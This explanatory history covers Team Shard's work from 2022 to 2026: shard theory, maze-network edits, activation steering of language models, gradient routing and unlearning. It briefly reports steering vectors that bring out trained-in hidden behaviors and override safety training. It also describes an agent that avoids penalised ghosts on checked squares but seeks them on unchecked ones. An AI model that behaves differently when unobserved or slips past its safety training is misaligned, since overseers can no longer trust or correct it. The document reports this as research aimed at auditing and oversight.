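# Team Shard: how Alex Turner's MATS research group formed and changed, 2022 to 2026

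## How Team Shard began in 2022

Team Shard is a small research group in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. It works within MATS, a mentorship program for new alignment researchers, and most of its members change each round. Alex Turner leads it, and Alex Cloud, a former member, has co-led it since early 2025. It is named after shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's 2022 account of how people and trained AI systems acquire values. In its first months, the team was three people trying to test the theory, with another researcher as their mentor. Its best-known work, on steering language models by changing the numbers they compute internally, came later.

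### MATS and its round numbers

MATS began as SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months, mostly in Berkeley, California. Each mentor or mentor team runs a "stream" with its own agenda, and in the early rounds mentors wrote the selection questions for their applicants. The plan for summer 2022 was four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial with a mentor and, if the trial went well, eight weeks of research in Berkeley. Participants received $6,000 for the first six weeks and $16,000 at the end.

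MATS counts 31 fellows and 7 mentors in that round and calls it the first full-scale program, although it was the second round. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reviewing the fifth round for its organizers, reported 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, an analysis of admissions from 2026, gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per round. (MATS changed its term from "scholar" to "fellow".) Researchers tend to date their work by round number, so a key is useful.

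| Round | Dates |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Winter 2021–22 |
| 2.0 | Summer 2022 |
| 3.0 | Winter 2022–23 |
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2025–26 |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 |
| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 |

### Shard theory

Turner spent his PhD proving theorems about optimal agents. By October 2022 he was a postdoc at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, the center's short notice about his work with Pope. Pope was a doctoral student in natural language processing at Oregon State University. Early in 2022 the two came to think that the usual arguments about AI risk were wrong to start from the question of what an AI's goal will be. Turner had never heard a good reason to expect an AI to have a single fixed goal. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues,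 2022), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum that began in July, set out their alternative.

Turner later boiled the theory down to three claims about deep learning systems, a category in which he includes the brain:

1. What such a system does depends on intermediate abstractions that it has learned to detect, for example whether a sentence is about cars.
2. Influences on its decisions specialize according to those abstractions. One circuit might push toward cheerful wording whenever the "cars" feature is active. These circuits are the shards.
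3. The system's overall behavior comes from all its shards acting together.

Friendship is an everyday example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the smile activates your brain's reward circuitry. That strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to visit and the idea for the joke. Those thoughts come more readily the next time your friend is nearby, and after enough repetitions you have what CHAI's notice calls a "friendship-shard." Because your friend was usually in view when the strengthening happened, the shard should be most active when your friend is in view. Turner thinks this explains why people care more about those they can see. On this account, whether you will go out tonight is easier to predict from who is in the room, how tired you are and how the last evening went than from which choice best serves your life's purpose.

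"Reward is not the optimization target", one of Turner's posts in the series, argues that a network trained on reward may learn to seek reward but will not necessarily do so. He thinks readers still have not fully understood it. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a function that scores what a system does, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the network. In the simplest version, the adjustment is the reward multiplied by the change in parameters that would have made the last action more probable. High reward therefore makes that action, and the computations that produced it, more likely in future. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent the reward or have it as a goal. The standard human example is heroin. People know that it would strongly activate their reward circuitry, but most avoid it because they can foresee what the habit would do to everything else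 they care about. Turner was partly correcting himself, since his doctoral papers on power-seeking treat reward as the agent's goal. He has written that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting one of them.

### The summer team and its mentor

Team Shard formed before Turner held a post at MATS, and he did not found it or recruit its members. The announced mentors for summer 2022 were Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. On paper, the team was part of the stream run by Wentworth, who studied what kinds of agents evolution, markets and machine learning tend to produce. Its core was David Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope. Udell, who wrote its status report, called it "a nebulous alignment research collective" that extended across the Berkeley alignment community. Turner belonged to that wider circle. He had helped invent the theory, was writing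 much of the post series, and commented on Udell's drafts.

*SERI MATS Program*, which opened applications for the next round on September 24, 2022, lists both Turner and Pope as mentors. Online training ran from November 7 to mid-December, and the research phase in Berkeley ran from January 3 to February 24, 2023. MATS called this its Winter 2022 cohort, while Turner says he has been a mentor since winter 2023. Both mean round 3.0, which spanned the new year. His MATS mentor profile, *Alex Turner*, also attributes his stream's work on a maze-solving network to that round.

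The team kept its name and some of its people. Pope went straight from team member to mentor and took on his own scholars. MATS lists Udell among the winter fellows who worked on Turner's first paper on steering language models. Turner therefore took over an existing team, though the ideas it was built on were partly his own.

### The plan of August 2022

Udell posted the status report on August 9, about a month into the research. The team planned to explain shard theory properly, register its predictions in advance, and then test them on reinforcement learning agents. Meanwhile, it would develop tools for looking inside language models. In the best case, the team would learn how to produce chosen values in an agent by varying what the agent was rewarded for and when.

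The first piece of evidence came from someone else's experiment. OpenAI had trained an agent to play Minecraft that could make a diamond pickaxe in as little as four minutes. In normal play, the intermediate steps, such as chopping wood and making simpler tools, are also the fastest route to the pickaxe, so watching the agent doesn't show whether it values the steps or the result. Karolis Ramanauskas gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start, and it still began punching trees and making basic tools. That fits shard theory's view that an agent can come to value the steps themselves, but Udell pointed out two confounds. OpenAI had given the agent smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, so it may simply have learned what it was directly taught. It was also not very competent, and may have been flailing. He thought that even without these problems, the result would amount to a single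 bit of evidence.

The team designed a test for itself using CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. It based its prediction on the theory's account of how reinforcement works. In *Shard Theory*, an overview that shares its title with the post series, Udell supposed that a baby's brain might strengthen every computation that was active in the half minute before a lollipop reached the baby's tongue, but not just before that half minute. Such a crude rule would also strengthen many computations that aren't about the lollipop. With enough repetitions, anything the learner can represent that helps even slightly to bring about reinforcement would gain some influence over its behavior. An agent rewarded for coins should therefore end up valuing all the things that reliably went with coins in training.

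To check, the team would put a trained agent in unfamiliar levels where coins and the things that usually appeared with them lay in different directions. If the agent took a detour to reach something and gave up something else to do so, it must place some value on what it reached. Udell wrote that shard theory would be very nearly falsified if the agent valued only the coins. The team mostly expected it to value everything that usually appeared with them too. If it valued only a small handful of those things, the result would fall in between.

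A reader then pointed out that other researchers had already found that CoinRun agents could learn to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Udell agreed that this was an instance of the in-between result and admitted that the team had not considered it enough in its planning. The experiment counts against the idea that rewarding an agent for coins makes it want only coins. It does not show an agent valuing everything that went with the coins, which was the bolder prediction that would have set shard theory apart.

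The team got further with language models. It replicated some of the core results of a paper that had traced where a GPT-style model stores facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It then trained a model on additional sentences full of values, and facts about those sentences seemed to be stored in the same place. One reader objected that finding where a model recalls an object's properties is a long way from editing what the model pursues. That seems right, because a model can store the sentence "honesty matters" like any other sentence without honesty influencing what it does.

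By then the team was already moving from CoinRun to text adventures. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, a follow-up post, describes using a language model called GPT-J to play Microsoft's TextWorld. The smaller GPT-2 had been hopeless at this, making up moves such as "I actually succeed in getting the gold out of the locked box." The team wanted to train a model to write out its reasoning before each move, and to ensure that the move depended on that reasoning, so that an observer could watch values form. It called the method Guiding Externalized Monologues. The team then planned to use what it learned about how values form to instill one target value ("corrigibility, niceness, or libertarianism") in a powerful language model, which researchers would use to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team conceded that the preliminary steps contained almost all of the original problem.

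The team finished little of this work. It completed the partial replication of the fact-storage paper. The CoinRun agent could play well, but the team seems never to have published the detour test. It was still setting up reinforcement training in TextWorld, and appears not to have published any results from that either. At the end of that first summer, the team had one suggestive anecdote from Minecraft in support of shard theory, and had run no test of its own that could have counted against the theory.

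### Objections

Several critics doubted that the experiments could have settled anything. One reader argued that if shard theory is false, it is probably false about capable systems, which might drop the crude proxies they picked up early in training and aim at something else. Everyone in machine learning already expects a weak agent to follow crude rules. The team accepted that its work would be "all for naught" if it taught nothing about systems that really plan. It argued that findings about weak systems might plausibly carry over to strong ones because both are large neural networks, but the experiments could not have tested this.

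Wentworth himself appears to have written the harshest comments on the follow-up post. He thought the team should begin with toy models, where it might know what to look for. He argued that behavior is not very informative and that a model's written reasoning would yield "a bunch of English kinda related to some values maybe" rather than expose the values themselves. The team replied that it would learn nothing about larger agents from very small ones, and that the Minecraft agent was too clumsy for anyone to tell its values from its mistakes. It said a language model that had to do its intermediate work on a written scratchpad would at least reveal much of that work, and the team could study the rest with other tools.

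Others asked what was new. Alignment researchers had long discussed mesa-optimizers, trained systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from the training objective. The team answered that it was betting on finding a lot of predictable structure in how different kinds of training produce different goals, a question most of the field did not think worth asking. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey from late August 2022, reflects the mixed reception. Its main author found the approach promising and liked the idea of reward as a teacher of values, but noted that commenters had told him it was old. A second contributor was unsure about the core claims but thought the research they had inspired was generally useful.

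A more technical objection concerned how shards are supposed to bargain. Udell gave the example of someone who turns down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming an egotist. On his account, the person's other shards are using their veto while they still have one. A reader pointed out that any agent that wants to keep its present goals would avoid law school for the same reason, whether or not it is made of shards. The heroin example has the same weakness. Both examples are evidence against the idea that people simply pursue reward, but not evidence for an internal negotiation. Udell also noted that people seem to get better with age at learning from old mistakes, sometimes just by thinking, and that the theory had no good account of how reflection alone could strengthen or weaken a shard.

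Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was on the same winter mentor list as Turner and Pope, criticized the theory's optimism. In October 2022 he responded to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. He argued that training focused only on diamonds would not produce much intelligence, and that training hard enough to require thinking would also reward many internal goals unrelated to diamonds. He added that any diamond-like goal that did form might be about glitter, or about being near diamonds.

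Turner generally holds that an AI's mixture of shards need not be perfect. The more weight its good shards carry, the more human welfare counts in its decisions, and he calls this "a game of inches." That works only if the good shards survive. Readers of Udell's overview asked what would stop the other shards from crushing them once an AI could rewrite itself. Udell answered that the good shards' only protection would be fighting for their own interests with some success, and he observed that people do keep a balance of many values. But people cannot edit their own brains, so their example is weakest for the case the readers raised. Udell granted that humans with that power might collapse onto one part of their values, though he did not expect it.

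In 2023, Pope discussed whether any evidence could count against shard theory on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He said it would be a problem for the theory if people were commonly anxious around tall sunflowers, because nothing in their history of reward would explain it. He admitted that most of the theory's successes concern things already known about people, but he made one prediction, that useful AI systems will not pursue roughly the same thing in every context.

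At the end of 2022, Turner gave up most of the arguing and switched to experiments. In October 2024, he still thought shard theory was broadly correct. He regretted not stating its claims as plain propositions, which are easier to criticize, and wished he had called it the "shard frame," since "theory" had confused people. He also hoped to supervise a formal version of shard theory one day. MATS's *Team Shard*, the stream's page for applicants, invites theory-minded applicants to help write it.

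## The turn to experiments and steering vectors, 2023 to 2024

Turner gives three reasons for switching to empirical work at the end of 2022. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was emotionally tired of arguing on LessWrong, the forum where he had been defending shard theory. And Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet doesn't achieve much. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, because someone would eventually ask how he did it, and then he could bring up shard theory.

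He later added that more theory had come to seem less important while he had not confirmed one of his basic suspicions, that real trained systems develop several goals that become active in different situations. His MATS 3.0 team began by investigating this suspicion.

### The maze network

The team studied a pretrained network from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun result had surprised the summer team, and did no training of its own. The network takes an image of a maze as input and outputs probabilities for moving in each direction or staying put. During training, a piece of cheese always lay somewhere in the top-right 5×5 corner, and reaching it earned a reward. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent (drawn as a mouse) sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

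In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They looked at about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Their simple statistical model used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

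The only behavioral test Turner proposed before the project began was whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's behavior. An agent that simply pursued reward as quickly as possible would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance, and cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. Shard theory predicts that cheese that looks close will activate the cheese shard more strongly. The effect appeared, and the paper reports that it mostly held across more than a dozen of Langosco's networks. But the three distances are quite correlated, and when Peli Grietzer reworked the statistics to account for this, he found strong evidence for the other two but only weak evidence for straight-line distance.

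The team then looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. The team identified by eye eleven channels with high values wherever the cheese was. It tested these channels by replacing their values with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

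The team then made the edit that Turner still shows people. They changed one number out of 32,768, setting channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid point for a chosen part of the maze, and the agent often went there. The edit worked best for targets near the agent's usual route to the top right, and the agent sometimes ignored the fake cheese, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Editing all eleven channels worked only slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must contain cheese-tracking machinery that the team didn't find.

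The "cheese vector" needs even less knowledge of the network. Put the mouse at the start of a maze and run the network twice, once with the cheese there and once without:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations at the starting square with cheese in the maze and subtracting its activations there without cheese. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese. The result is trivial at the starting square, where the subtraction simply restores the no-cheese activations, but not at other squares, where the network receives different input and was never trained to work with a fixed vector subtracted from its activations. Oddly, adding the cheese vector did not make the agent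 more attracted to cheese. Adding a similar "top-right vector" did strengthen the agent's attraction to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

### How far the maze supports shard theory

Turner has said he would not have tried the project or its edits without shard theory, though he also said he hadn't carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved. The network's behavior does fit the theory, since it has more than one goal and the situation affects which one it follows.

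But this result was not surprising. When the cheese is always in the corner, training does not reward a network for distinguishing "get the cheese" from "go to the corner." Langosco's group had already shown the mixed behavior, and the team picked this network because of it. Someone who thinks of neural networks as bundles of rough heuristics would have predicted much the same thing. Shard theory's more distinctive claim is that you can work out from an agent's history of reward which values it will form. Testing that would require writing down predictions for several training set-ups and then checking them. The straight-line distance was the closest this work came to such a prediction, and it came out as the weakest of the three.

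A reader of the team's first write-up raised a different objection, that channel 55 might hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is rather than part of its motivation to seek cheese. Moving the pin on someone's map sends them to the wrong place without changing what they want, and the +5.5 edit looks a lot like that. The cheese vector is open to the same reading, since Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often amounts to hiding the cheese from the network. So the study usefully located something the agent's goal-seeking depends on, but it's a stretch to say it found the goal.

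Another reader expected newer reinforcement learning algorithms to produce agents that look more like pure reward maximizers. The summer team had faced the same problem of weak agents, and experiments on a 3.5-million-parameter maze network could not resolve it.

### Activation addition

In January 2023, having seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. The team tried it on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call the method activation addition. It goes like this:

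1. Pick two prompts that differ in the property you care about, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same length.
2. Run the model on each and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a number that sets the strength.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the scaled vector to the activations at the same layer near the start of the text, and let the model carry on.

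In symbols, with h for the new prompt's activations at that layer, h₊ and h₋ for those of the two contrasting prompts, and c for the strength:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the layer held only two numbers per word (GPT-2-XL has 1,600). If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), the steering vector is their difference, (2, −1). Multiplying it by c = 2 gives (4, −2). If the new prompt would normally produce (0, 4), adding the scaled vector changes that to (4, 2), and the model continues from there.

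With the real love vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When the team added a vector made from a prompt about weddings at the best layer, over 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. The wedding vector also improved the model's predictions of text about weddings without worsening its predictions of other text, which suggests that it did more than make the model produce a few specific words.

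The first version of the paper tested only GPT-2-XL. A later one added newer models and harder comparisons. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering cut the toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, compared with 0.122 for the best rival method, but made the text somewhat less fluent. For LLaMA-3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. The paper also reports the best results at the time for turning negative film reviews positive. The prompting baseline in the toxicity test scored 0.200, worse than leaving the model alone, so beating it is weak evidence of how steering compares with a good prompt.

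Turner credits the term "steering vector" to Subramani and colleagues, who used it in 2022. They searched for a vector that would make a model produce a particular sentence, and had to run a new optimization for each sentence. Activation addition instead gets its vector by running the model twice and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Image researchers had been doing something similar since at least 2016, when they found directions that made generated faces smile. At about the same time as the Turner team's work, Li and colleagues independently steered a language model toward truthful answers.

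### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from one pair of prompts picks up whatever else differs between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

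v = (1/N) × Σ (activations with the matching answer − activations with the opposite answer)

where N is the number of pairs. Differences that have nothing to do with the behavior should mostly cancel out. They then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviors on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to be corrected. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for willingness to be corrected raised the average probability of the answer that accepts correction from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. Scores on a general knowledge test were 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending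 on the vector. Stronger steering made the models' writing worse.

The exciting claim was that steering could add to the effects of prompting and finetuning. For most behaviors, it pushed the model further than a system prompt alone, but it went beyond finetuning in both directions for only three of the seven. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tuned the finetuning carefully or searched hard for good prompts.

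Team Shard lists this paper among its own work, which is only partly accurate. The acknowledgements thank the MATS team without naming a stream. According to her MATS alumni profile, lead author Nina Panickssery was in Evan Hubinger's stream in summer 2023. Turner also says that Hubinger supervised Panickssery, while he himself supervised Nick Gabrieli and Julian Schulz, organized the writing and supplied the original activation addition idea. He credits Panickssery with the idea of using a whole dataset of pairs and with most of the experiments. She had thanked Turner for feedback and ideas in an earlier post from her time with Hubinger, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major language-processing conference.

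### Searching without a target

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what to steer toward. Andrew Mack, a scholar in Turner's MATS 5.0 stream, dropped that requirement. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, he described training a vector to make as big a difference as possible to what happens later in the model. Write h for the activations at an early layer, and F for everything the model does between there and a later layer. The search looks for the vector θ, of some fixed length, that maximizes

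‖F(h + θ) − F(h)‖

The length of θ is fixed because otherwise the search could just make it enormous. To get more vectors, you repeat the search and require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The objective doesn't specify any behavior, and the search needs only one prompt.

Many of the vectors produced coherent changes in behavior rather than gibberish. One made a chat model answer in Python, and another made it talk as if it were an alien species. Some brought out hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into a model, and some overrode safety training. This makes the method interesting for auditing, because it can reveal behaviors nobody thought to test for. Someone still has to read the outputs to work out what each vector does.

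In summer 2024 another of Turner's scholars took a vector that made a small Qwen model write code and searched for others with the same effect, all at right angles to it and to each other. Roughly the first 800 worked, which was surprising because a model with a single direction meaning "write code" shouldn't have room for that many unrelated ones. The new vectors were much longer than the original and stopped working when shrunk to its length. One reader suggested that each contained a little of one true coding direction. Averaging them did produce code once the scholar scaled the average back up, which fits that explanation, but the scholar remained confused. At the least, a vector can produce a behavior without being the model's own representation of that behavior.

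### The Gemini result

By the end of 2023 Turner was at Google DeepMind, and his first project was to try steering on the company's large models. He wrote that he hoped and expected steering would work as well on frontier models as it had on Llama 2. He later added a note to that sentence saying he had been wrong.

Averaging over pairs worked well on Gemini 1.0 but didn't seem to work on Gemini 1.5. Turner and Mark Kurzeja switched to BiDPO, which trains the vector directly so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes the wrong one more likely. The first results looked very promising. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the vector raised the score of the first Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 points. Putting the same 256 training questions in the prompt raised it by only 4, and LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute, raised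 it by about 18.

When Gemini 1.5 was updated, the vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but 256 examples in the prompt now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. Combining the vector with LoRA no longer helped. An internal client that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with a system prompt. An encouraging result on a second test turned out to come from reversed answer labels. The two researchers also came to distrust TruthfulQA, because the vector might only have made the model better at spotting patterns in the questions.

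Steering raised a benchmark score, but it stopped being better than the obvious alternatives, and Kurzeja and Turner ended the project. They called the result "largely negative." In hindsight, they thought steering had looked good because the first Gemini 1.5 was unusually bad at learning from examples in its prompt.

### Steering against prompting and finetuning since 2025

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the broad comparison that the early papers lacked. They tried to get two of Google's Gemma 2 models to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read well. A low grade on any of these lowered the overall score, so an answer that mentioned the concept but ignored the instruction or read badly scored poorly.

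| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Difference in means, which is close to the method Panickssery and colleagues used, scored far below prompting. Prompting's lead also grew on the larger model, much as it had when Gemini improved. The comparison was not a full test of the older method, because Wu and colleagues did not use its closely matched question pairs, and their concepts were mostly narrower than something like sycophancy. They also tested each method by itself, whereas the main advantage claimed in the Llama 2 paper was that steering could be combined with a prompt. Difference in means had the highest average score of any method at detecting whether a concept was present in a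 text.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly defends sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labels. It replies to Wu and colleagues, using their benchmark, and argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. Clark (2026) reports that a more complicated trained method beat prompting on five of six values in a test of everyday moral dilemmas, but the model had only 1 billion parameters, and prompting is probably weakest on small models.

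Steering vectors can also be unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All of them worked on average, but the effect varied a lot between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, likewise found steering unreliable for many behaviors. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that the results varied substantially. Newer kinds of model may present further problems. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, from ICML 2026, is about a failure to transfer steering to a model trained to reason.

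People have kept using the technique despite this. In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes subtracting activations between contrasting examples as the more typical way to steer, and cites Subramani, Turner and Panickssery among others. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* explains that adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, which works when the model represents a concept along a straight line. For concepts that lie along a curve, the company tries to fix this limitation by steering along the curve instead.

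## Gradient routing, unlearning and later training methods, 2024 to 2026

Steering changes a trained model's behavior only while the vector is applied. In summer 2024, Turner's MATS 6.0 scholars turned to changing how models are trained. They wanted to choose in advance which part of a network would learn a given skill, so that a developer could later remove the skill by deleting that part.

### Gradient routing

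Training normally lets every example change the whole network. The network processes the example, and an algorithm measures the error and works backward through the layers to calculate a gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed limiting which parameters each example can adjust. It works like this:

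1. Sort the training data into groups, such as text about viruses and all other text.
2. Assign a group to a part of the network.
3. Run each example through the whole network as usual.
4. On the way back, multiply the gradient by a mask, which is 1 where the example may cause changes and 0 where it may not.
5. After training, delete the assigned part if you don't want what it learned.

In symbols, let g(v) be the gradient at some point v in the network, and let u stand for each point that v feeds into. Then

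g(v) = Σ α(v,u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every such u. The term ∂u/∂v is how strongly v affects u, and α(v,u) is the mask on the connection between them. Each training example can have its own masks. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training.

The team's simplest demonstration used pictures of handwritten digits. An encoder network turned each picture into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder network was trained to redraw the picture from the code. The team wanted the first 16 numbers to hold the information about digits 0 to 4, and the last 16 to hold the information about 5 to 9. Suppose the picture is a 3, and the gradients (with invented values) are −0.4 at the 1st number of the code and 0.3 at the 20th. The mask for a 3 is 1 for the first 16 numbers and 0 for the rest, so the gradients become −0.4 and 0. The update then trains the encoder to describe the 3 better through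 the 1st number, and the 20th contributes nothing. For a 7, the mask is reversed. The team also penalized the total size of the 32 numbers, which encourages the encoder to keep the unneeded half close to zero.

To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw the digits 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. This is hard to achieve, because an ordinary network of this kind trained on only half the digits can still redraw the other half quite well.

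Labels good enough for routing could also be used to remove the labeled data before training. The team argues for routing instead because of an effect it calls absorption. It trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that whenever the next word was "California", most of the middle layers could learn from it only through one of the many numbers they pass along. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the team had not routed those words. Adding to that one number steered the model toward writing about California, whereas a normal steering vector changes all the numbers. The team's explanation is that once the assigned part has learned something, it helps with related examples too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. If that is right, routing can catch examples that the labels missed.

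### The first unlearning and oversight tests

The team tested this by trying to remove knowledge of forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The stories to forget were the 20% that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. The researchers added extra neurons to the model, routed selected words from those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. They then briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. To see whether the knowledge was really gone, they finetuned the model on 64 forest stories.

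Leaving the forest stories out of training held up best against the finetuning when every one of them had a label, but routing did better than this filtering and two other methods when some labels were missing. Routing also worsened performance on all the other stories, and the loss grew as the team routed more data.

The test on a 700-million-parameter model is less convincing. The team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially did more harm outside virology. The team then retrained the model on web text, followed by two virology documents, which is a weak attempt to recover the deleted knowledge. The loss ended up 0.18 above its original level on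 virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The virology figure was still 0.17 when the 20 routed words were left out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than those words.

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on the reinforcement learning problem of training an agent when you can check only some of what it does. In a 5×5 grid, the agent could walk to a diamond, which the team wanted, or to a ghost, which it didn't. The training process distinguished the two only on checked squares, and the agent could see which squares were checked. Ordinary training with a penalty for reaching a ghost on a checked square produced an agent that avoided those ghosts but went to nearby ones on unchecked squares.

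The routed agent had two modules. When it reached a checked square, training updated only the diamond module if the square held a diamond, and only the ghost module if it held a ghost. After training, the team used the diamond module to control the agent. With 5% of squares checked, this agent did about as well as the other methods did with 30%, and it had some success even at 1%. Training took 328 million steps in a tiny world. The method also requires that the agent still behave coherently after losing a module, which the team warned won't hold in general. Results depended heavily on the choice of data, network region and mask values.

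### Routing in larger models

AI companies would need routing to work on much larger models and on subjects they might actually restrict. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled routing to models with 5 billion parameters. Most of its authors were at the company AE Studio, and it was not a MATS project, but Cloud, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

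Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives a model a small extra module for each restricted subject. A company could train one model and switch on the virology module only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. During training, text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, while modules for other subjects stay off. The same text updates the shared part of the network only sometimes (half the time in the main experiment).

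That experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Data filtering needed five separately trained models to offer five combinations of subjects. GRAM came close to matching them with one model and a fifth of the training. But so did the more familiar method of training a general model and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject.

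GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were switched on at once, because the LoRA adapters interfered with each other. It also did better when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured a model's remaining knowledge as the share of normal training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On removed subjects, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. This result is consistent with absorption, here on realistic subjects. Part of GRAM's 0.60 reflects general language skill, which is not meant to be removed.

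As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering left them further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. That is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one training run each, and GRAM's performance on the subject it was supposed to keep was oddly high at 5 billion. The researchers also did not test the effect of further training the model to act as an assistant, which could erode the separation.

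### Unlearning by distillation

Gradient routing has to be planned before a model is trained. In winter 2025, the MATS 7.0 team, with Cloud now a co-mentor, looked for a way to remove capabilities from models that already have them. The usual unlearning methods finetune a model until it does badly on the unwanted subject, but a few more steps of finetuning can bring the capability back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that even a perfect version of this approach would have the same problem.

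They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model represents the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they finetuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Training on outputs can stop a model from using knowledge that remains in its parameters.

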